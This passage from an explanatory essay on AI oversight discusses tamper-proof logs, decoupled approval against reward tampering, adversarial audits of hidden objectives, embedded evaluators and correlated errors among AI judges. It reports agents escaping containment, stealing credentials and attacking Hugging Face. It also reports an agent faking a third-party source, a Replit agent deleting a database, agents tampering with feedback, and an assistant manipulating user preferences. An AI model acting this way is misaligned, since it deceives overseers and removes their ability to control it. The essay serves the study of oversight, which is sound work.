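An infrastructure log is independent only if the agent cannot change old entries, stop the recorder or choose what it records. A company can store the log on a separate machine and give the agent's account no rights there, but an agent that obtains an administrator's password could undo this. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI agents escaped containment in 2026, obtained secret keys and credentials inside the company, and broke into several systems over two months before anyone realized what they were doing. A company therefore has to protect its passwords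 as well as the log, and make sure somebody reads the log.

Third parties often keep records for their own purposes, so an overseer may only have to ask for them. Li and colleagues cite a report by the consulting firm Deloitte, published by the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. The error became public after a university researcher alerted the media. Anyone can detect such an error by comparing the quotation with the judgment, which the writer of the report doesn't control. The overseer still has to check who supplied the outside record. The agent that cited its own list of lakes had uploaded it as a web page that only looked like a third party's.

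To measure outcomes directly, the approver could have someone buy a product through an ordinary customer account after every release. She would learn whether the payment worked, but not whether the agent had introduced a security flaw. Outcome measurements can also come too late. Li and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database without authorization. A count of the remaining customer records would have revealed the loss but not prevented it.

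Public traces are available even to people with no access to the company. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examine whether open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, could detect AI systems operating outside human control. They interviewed 14 experts and rated 12 kinds of trace. Transcripts that users share scored high for both feasibility and value, as did work far more thorough or sophisticated than a task requires. Unexpected connections or copies of a system scored high for value but low for feasibility, unless regulators have access to private data.

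The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has tried the first of these methods. Bollinger and colleagues report that it collected more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts and identified 698 credible scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period. These figures can't be used to estimate how often AI systems scheme, because people choose which conversations to share and probably favor strange ones. More users, more sharing or worse behavior could have contributed to the rise. The transcripts also contain mostly what a system told its user, so they provide less evidence of what it did elsewhere.

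Bollinger and colleagues describe open-source methods as a complement to other monitoring. They acknowledge that these methods cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that companies hold many of the most informative traces. Nobody has tested their framework on a confirmed loss of control, because they know of none.

### The EU's record-keeping duties

The EU AI Act will require some of these records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems in use. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Li and colleagues note that the oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

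Neither article requires the log to be protected from changes by the system. A log that the system can edit could therefore meet the wording of Article 12, although it would be poor evidence if the system had reason to change it.

The duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). An agent that prepares ordinary software releases would probably not count as high-risk, so the approver's company would have to decide for itself where to keep the log.

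### Removing the reward for corrupting feedback

If a company cannot put a channel beyond an agent's influence, it may still be able to train the agent so that the agent gains nothing by corrupting the feedback. Uesato and colleagues propose decoupled approval, in which the overseer scores a different action from the one the agent carries out.

Suppose the agent can either work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 5 to the next score the computer records.

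| What the agent does | Recorded score for working | Recorded score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 1 | 0 |
| Tampers | 6 | 5 |

Suppose working deserves a score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 5 to whatever score the overseer gives. Ordinary training scores the action the agent took, so working gets 1, tampering gets 5, and the agent learns to tamper. Under decoupled approval, the computer draws two actions independently from the agent's current policy. The agent carries out one, the overseer scores the other, and training adjusts only the policy's tendency to choose the scored action. If working and tampering are equally likely in each draw, the agent tampers half the time, which raises the average score for each action by 2.5. Working then averages 3.5 and tampering 2.5, so working keeps its true advantage of 1.

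For the general case, let s be the situation, a the action taken and k the action scored. Let δ(s, k) be the overseer's true score, and c the amount that tampering adds. One version of the method adjusts the policy π in proportion to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) × ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)],

where ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction of change that makes k more likely. The corruption c depends on a, which the computer drew separately from k, and the average of ∇ log π(k | s) is zero. The term containing c therefore disappears, and on average the agent learns as if nobody had tampered.

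Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The world stored each score as the distance between two blocks, which the agents could move. Where the table gives two figures, each comes from a different learning algorithm.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
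| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |
| Feedback that agents could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The penalty failed because the agent learned to tamper in ways the detector missed. Most of the improvement over standard training came from using approval as feedback, since each score covers an action's long-term merit, so the agent has no reason to set up later chances to tamper. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and with one algorithm the agent tampered at the same rate as the agent with secure feedback.

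The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The overseer must accurately score even actions that the agent never carries out, which may be harder than judging a result. In the experiment, a trained network did the scoring instead of people. Tampering must also add the same amount to the score of every action in a given situation. If an agent persuaded the overseer that skipping tests was harmless, it would raise her score for skipping tests in particular, and the correction would fail. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. They also leave open how the method behaves when an agent generalizes from its training to new situations.

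Even when it works, decoupled approval doesn't tell the overseer what the agent did. She still needs a channel for that.

### When the system changes what is being measured

A system can leave an independent channel alone but change the part of the world that the channel measures. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant, trained to increase its user's satisfaction, that might learn to shift her preferences to make her easier to satisfy. A survey would then measure her satisfaction accurately, but a high score would not mean that the assistant had served her original preferences.

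Some of these cases come from measuring the wrong fact. If the approver counts complaints, the agent could reduce the count by fixing faults or by making the complaint form hard to find. The bank's count of completed payments is a better measure of whether the payment page works, because it is hard to increase that count without helping customers pay.

An independent data channel is not available when the goal is a person's satisfaction or trust, since the system can influence the person herself. A company could ask users what they want before they start using its assistant, or compare them with people who don't use it. These comparisons might reveal a shift in preferences, but somebody would still have to decide whether the shift came from manipulation or an ordinary change of mind.

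### When there is too much to read

Even when raw data reaches overseers without passing through an agent, there can be too much of it for people to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them all at 30 seconds each would take about 580 hours, or nearly five working weeks for each of the three investigators.

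The investigators used AI to help analyze the data, including models similar to those that carried out the attack. The Indian Express reports that the agents' reasoning often swayed these models. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous." An overseer who reads only such an analysis still depends on AI, even if the underlying data are complete.

She is still better off than she would be with only the agent's report, because she can compare the analysis with the original messages. She can also read a random sample of them. If 1% of the messages discuss an attack, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one such message. But if only ten of the 70,000 do, the chance falls to about 4%. For rare events, a simple program that lists every connection to an outside company may be more useful, since it does not have to interpret what the agents wrote.

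### Cost and privacy

Separate channels cost money, although some are cheap compared with the harm they can reveal. West Virginia University's emissions research center proposed a budget of about $194,000 for its diesel study and received about $69,000, according to slides by CAFEE (2019). Volkswagen had installed the software in nearly half a million American cars, so the study cost about 14 cents per car. But the slides also credit "serendipity" with a major role, so a fair estimate of the cost of independent measurement would have to include the studies that found nothing.

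An independent channel that rarely finds a problem is hard to keep. In 2004, 25 years after Three Mile Island, American reactor owners sought looser rules on separate valve indicators in the BWR Owners' Group's *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System*. The owners had an interest in lower costs, and overseers of AI should expect similar requests. They can ask whether another instrument already measures the same event and is not subject to the same faults.

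Privacy limits which channels an overseer can use. If an agent answers customers' emails, its log will be full of those emails. The log helps protect the company from the agent, but it may expose customers' information to whoever reads it. The approver can avoid some of this exposure by asking the bank for the number of failed payments without names or amounts, but investigating a particular failure may require those details.

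For monitoring from outside the company, Bollinger and colleagues favor watching traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models, a detection point they call the most reliable now available. They acknowledge that tapping it would need different legal authority and oversight than the public methods they propose would. The providers can already see much of this traffic, so an outside monitor would need an agreement with them or a law that gives it access.

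## Adversarial auditing: access, incentives and results

An independent channel helps only if somebody examines it, and a reviewer who reads only what the developer submits may never learn that the channel exists. In an adversarial audit, the auditor's task is to find faults, and the auditor benefits from finding them. The auditor also chooses what to examine and collects the evidence directly. In a review of submitted documents, the developer makes most of the choices about scope and evidence.

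Choosing what to examine matters even when every document is accurate. Suppose, as before, that the release agent designs a test that passes 60 of 100 releases, and 30 of those 60 are unsafe. A reviewer who reads the 60 reports will see 60 accurate statements that a release passed. An auditor who picks ten of those releases at random and tests them herself has about one chance in 2,500 of picking only safe ones, so if her tests work, she will almost certainly discover the problem.

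An auditor paid for each fault may report trivial or imaginary ones. The company can guard against this when a fault comes with proof, such as an input that crashes the program. A claim that a model has a hidden goal is much harder to confirm, so researchers practice on models in which they have planted faults.

### Auditing games

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They wanted a model that pursued high scores from reward models even when doing so conflicted with what people want. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these biases and to hide this. The model also exploited biases described only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general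 objective rather than a set of specific behaviors.

Four teams who knew nothing about this training then had three days to investigate the model. Three could inspect its weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

The failure of one restricted team is weak evidence that access matters. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the restricted team. That team lacked the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more. The data may have been especially helpful because they included documents describing the biases. The training data may contain no such description of a fault that arises by accident.

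*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models instead of one. The researchers planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, including flattery, secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behavior in two ways and trained the models not to confess in two ways, which produced four models for each behavior. One planting method used 40,000 invented documents about the behavior, a technique inspired by Marks and colleagues, and the other used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it.

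The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the auditing agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and results from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that alters the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |
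| Chat and a second model that writes many varied prompts (three versions) | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |

Giving the agent more tools did not reliably help. Some tools produced good clues in separate tests, but the agent used them too little, could not tell the clues from noise, or failed to turn the clues into a hypothesis. Which tools helped also depended on the fault. With chat alone, the agent identified a behavior concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but identified undue deference to users in only 17. With the other automated auditor's results, it identified the deference in 41 runs and the animal welfare behavior in 37.

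Success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the fault. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained with documents. On models trained with demonstrations, it did only modestly better than chat, and most of that gain disappeared when the models were trained more strongly against confessing.

It is hard to predict how auditors would do with faults that arise in ordinary training, because two artificial ways of planting the same behavior gave such different results. Natural faults may also be vaguer than "flatters the user," and several may occur together. The auditing agent knew that there was a behavior to find. Since all 56 models had one, the success rates don't show how often the agent would report a behavior in a model that had none. An overseer who received ten guesses would still have to investigate each of them.

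Planted faults are more useful for comparing auditors. An overseer could give two firms the same models, some with planted faults, and see which firm finds more of them and raises fewer false alarms.

### How much an auditor needs to see

In early 2024, outside auditors of the leading commercial models mostly had black-box access, meaning they could send a model inputs and study its outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) compared this with what auditors could do with more access.

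| Access | What the auditor gets | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Standard tests and attempts to provoke bad behavior |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible outputs | Searches that use this information to find failures |
| White-box | The weights and activations, and the ability to retrain the model | Study of the model's internal workings, and retraining that brings out hidden abilities |
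| "De facto" white-box | The ability to run any process on the model, but not to copy it | The same analyses with less risk of theft |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to its cause and designing better tests |

One argument against relying on black-box access is that a model has too many possible inputs to test them all. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in 100,000. An auditor who tries 10,000 random inputs has only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault. She can do better by guessing which inputs might cause trouble, but then her results depend on her guesses. If she had the training data, she could look for examples that might have taught the model to misbehave.

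Black-box access also hides which part of a system produced a result. If a separate filter blocks a dangerous answer, the auditor sees a refusal and cannot tell whether the model would have refused without the filter. A developer who knows the tests can also change how the model answers them without fixing the underlying flaw. Volkswagen's software similarly lowered emissions only during laboratory tests.

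*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as a minimum. Such access provides concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, works whatever the system's internal design, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and lets auditors repeat queries easily. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more access, so it conflicts less with Casper and colleagues' position than the two titles suggest.

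AuditBench gives some support to black-box methods, because the most successful tools needed no access to the model's internal state. But these tools let the auditor do more than an ordinary customer could in a chat window, such as writing the start of the model's answer. The auditor was also a fairly small AI model, which may have made poor use of complicated internal evidence. Until auditors can use such evidence better, records of training and internal tests may be more useful to them than the weights.

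Access also determines how much a clean result means. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what the auditor could see and which methods she used. If a team searches the training data for weeks and finds no hidden objective, that is fairly strong evidence that there isn't one. The same finding is weak evidence if the team only exchanged messages with the model for an afternoon.

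### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with full access may still have a reason to report less than she finds. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, the state had required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator.

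The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no auditing firm could inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a plant that disliked its auditor's findings could hire a more lenient one. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Some auditors had apparently not taken all the measurements they reported.

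The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
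4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

To compare the two systems, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants that had kept the old one. At those plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. Under the new system, such false readings were 80% less likely, a drop of 23 percentage points.

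Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of plants in the old one. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations.

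The experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, because the plants received them all together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. Without back-checks, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side for a good report. And if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, an auditor would have a reason to skip the measurements.

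### What could carry over to AI

Back-checks seem the easiest part to copy. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an auditor's tests on the same version of a model, which is simpler than returning to a factory whose emissions change from week to week. An auditor who invented one result for each of 15 clients would have about a 96% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. But a mismatch would be weaker evidence of a bad audit than it is for factories, because two honest teams may disagree about whether a model's answer was deceptive, while chemists agree on how to measure sulfur dioxide.

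Central payment would require developers to contribute to a fund that someone else controls and uses to pay auditors. An auditor would no longer have to please a client to get paid, but an AI auditor often also needs the client's permission to examine its models. If a company can refuse to show her its next model, she has a reason to be lenient even if it doesn't pay her. A legal right of access might therefore protect her independence more than changing who pays her would.

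Random assignment needs enough auditors who can do the same job. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms were auditing the plants. Far fewer organizations can examine the most capable AI models, and they specialize in different methods. A lottery may therefore make little sense, but an outside body could still choose among the qualified organizations.

Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run more cleanly on the day. Similarly, a model that recognizes a test could behave better during it, and changing how auditors are paid cannot solve this. The reform also relied on a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity. Developers who face no comparable penalty would have less reason to respond to an accurate report.

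### Auditors who depend on the developer

An outside examiner can end up in much the same position as the release approver. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review in which six people tried, as adversarial auditors would, to show that Google DeepMind's system was unsafe. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. But they worked from published documents, and their only contact with the company was some clarification before they started and a chance for it to comment on their draft.

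They had no system model, a description of what the safety case covered and how its parts fitted together. They could not tell whether "the AI model" meant only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" might have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also lacked the documents that normally support a safety case, such as a hazard analysis, and did not know whether these existed.

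The reviewers filled some gaps in the safety case themselves. It did not define "severe harm," so they chose a threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. They also wrote an account of how the system might cause such harm. This work helped them understand the risks, but they could not learn from it what DeepMind had assumed.

Their review still produced a substantial criticism. DeepMind had argued that a misaligned system would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops most people from doing so. The reviewers pointed to CrowdStrike, a security company that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 with a single faulty update, though nobody had hidden anything. An outsider can find this kind of flaw by reading an argument closely, but can't find a missing log or a failed internal test that way.

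METR and Redwood Research had much better access in a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses that outsiders reading public documents would have been unlikely to discover.

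The researchers were escorted on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The two research groups could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

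Such restrictions can be looser. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the four participating companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement reveals no secrets but lets readers know whether the missing material could change the result.

Lack of time can limit an audit as much as secrecy. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI for their analysis. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview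 staff and search the training data for similar behavior.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

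OpenAI has since begun a program that gives outsiders less access than Altman promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as linking the program to its commitments under the accord. OpenAI agreed on different terms with each assessor.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see | Known limits |
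|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behavior | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview and can withhold information |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | "Agreed" access and resources | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
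| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | A handful of models with their raw reasoning traces, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of such an agreement. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will take no payment for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member. It also decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can take the matter to a safety committee of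 the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

Compared with the Gujarat reform, this arrangement deals with payment but still lets the audited company decide who audits it and what they see. The right to publish refusals partly substitutes for a right of access. If OpenAI refuses a request for certain transcripts, readers can at least ask why, much as the approver can draw conclusions from a missing test score if she knows the score exists.

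Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months, negotiated a similar right. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the freedom to publicly explain the limits of Apollo's work an essential part of the agreement.

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. This could discourage the people who know where to look. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet,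 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors and its decision to act voluntarily, but concluded that the program fell short of Altman's commitment. Both judgments seem fair. The assessors will see material that outsiders have rarely seen, but OpenAI can still decide how much of it they see.

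Two California bills from 2025 offered other ways to organize audits. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would have gained some protection against lawsuits. Because certification was voluntary and several organizations could offer it, developers might have favored the most lenient, as Gujarat's factories did. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enroll with a state agency, which would also receive reports of misconduct. A public register makes it easier to identify a bad auditor, but it does not stop a company from choosing one it expects to be lenient.

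### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors see. A model's weights can be worth billions of dollars, and each additional person or computer with access creates another way to steal them. The Straits Times reports that AI companies also worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. Publishing a weakness in a monitoring system could help attackers, or a later model that learns about it from its training data.

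Casper and colleagues argue that companies can manage much of this risk without restricting auditors to queries. Software can let an auditor analyze a model without being able to copy it. She can also work in a secure room, under a contract that penalizes leaks, as auditors in other industries do. The pilot at OpenAI used several of these precautions, and two outsiders could still examine internal code.

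A company has a security reason to screen auditors for conflicts of interest and to keep its devices on site. Security is a weaker reason for letting the company choose which employees an auditor may interview, because those employees already know the secrets and a confidentiality agreement can cover the conversation.

Some delay before publication is also reasonable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A fixed deadline would keep developers from using the delay to bury a finding, and the assessor could use the time to test the fix.

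When evidence has to stay secret, the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recommend that the developer state that it exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. They think auditors should get more access when the stakes of the decision are higher. A summary and a few random checks might be enough for an ordinary software release, but an auditor would need to see the evidence itself for a model that could disrupt services used by billions of people.

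## Several sources: corroboration, opposition and shared error

Suppose the release agent, a second model and an outside auditor all conclude that a release is sound. Their agreement is strong evidence only if they were unlikely to make the same mistake. Under Goldman's formula, a reviewer who just repeats another's verdict adds no evidence. Most real sources fall between repetition and independence, so an overseer has to estimate how much their errors overlap.

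### Three reviewers and one blind spot

Suppose three reviewers check every release, and each misses 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss a particular fault is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000. Now suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, such as a kind of fault that none of them has learned to look for. Of every 100 faults, five fall in the blind spot and all three reviewers miss them. Each reviewer also misses five of the other 95, independently of the others. The chance that all three miss a fault is then

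0.05 + 0.95 × (5/95)³ ≈ 0.0501,

or about one in 20. Almost all of these joint misses are common-mode errors, mistakes that several sources make together because they share a cause. More reviewers with the same blind spot would hardly help. Ten independent reviewers would all miss only one fault in ten billion, but ten who shared the blind spot would still all miss one in 20.

The overlap also changes how confident the approver should be. Suppose 20% of releases have a fault and the reviewers never raise a false alarm. One clean review lowers the chance of a fault to 2.4%. Two more clean reviews cut that about a hundredfold, to 0.025%, if all three reviewers are independent, but only by about half, to 1.2%, if they share the blind spot.

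Statisticians often express this loss as an effective number of sources:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between two sources' errors. If ρ is 0, each source counts in full. If ρ is 1, they count as one source together. In the example ρ is about 0.47, so the three reviewers are worth about 1.5 independent ones. Because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, even a thousand such reviewers would be worth only about 2.1.

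### Programs written separately that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several people or teams write programs for the same task and the system follows the majority when the outputs differ. They had estimated the reliability of such systems by assuming that separately written programs would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Every program passed 200 randomly generated tests before entering the experiment. The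 researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two tests.

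Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, so a shared teacher or classroom cannot explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

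Their data also show that a second program was still useful. On average, a program failed about 700 times in a million tests, while two programs chosen at random failed together only about 13 times. If the programs had failed independently, that number would have been less than one. Comparing two programs would have exposed most failures, but it could have missed many more than independence would predict.

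The result comes from one fairly small task, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that it would hold for every program. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it.

Engineers also can't easily prove independence by running more tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. The approver would have a milder version of this difficulty, because ruling out a small shared blind spot takes many more tests than finding a large one. If one fault in 20 gets past all three of her reviewers, planting 60 faults gives her a 95% chance of seeing this happen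 at least once. But to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 gets past all three, she would have to plant about 3,000 faults and have at least one reviewer catch each of them.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

AI models have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on overlapping data with similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second set, they did so 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance.

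Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They had to allow for the fact that two accurate models will usually agree because both are right. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

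where the chance figure depends on how accurate each model is. A κ of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. More capable models had a higher κ, even when different companies had made them.

Three papers from 2026 estimated how many independent judges a panel of models is equivalent to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models whether one sentence implied, contradicted or was neutral toward another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check labels for products sold online.

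| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 judges |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 judges |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 judges |
| *SynthAVE*: models with various prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 judges |

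The nine models that Kohli used as judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of the questions were ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer could be a reasonable minority view. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, so people also share errors, though less than the models did.

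The three newest models in the table were individually the most accurate, at 91% to 93%, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Choosing models from different companies did not remove the overlap. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

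Adding a less similar model can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open models were only weakly correlated (0.07). A mixed panel of 11 models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for its six leading models alone. But the small models made many more errors than the leading ones, and the mixed panel's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone.

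A panel of judges can still be useful when their errors are correlated. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members, although its 21 judges were equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. Kohli's panel did not clearly beat its best member on any task, but an overseer would need the correct answers to identify that member.

### When the reviewer resembles the author

The same overlap can exist between a reviewer and the model whose work it reviews. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the grader's own company. A grader that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer as correct when another model gives it.

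In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model judged that a smaller Qwen model had answered 71% of questions correctly and a Llama model 67%. When the same questions had multiple-choice options, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the grader had ranked them in the wrong order. Across nine graders, models more similar to the grader received higher scores even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Goel and colleagues point out that this correlation does not prove that similarity caused the higher scores.

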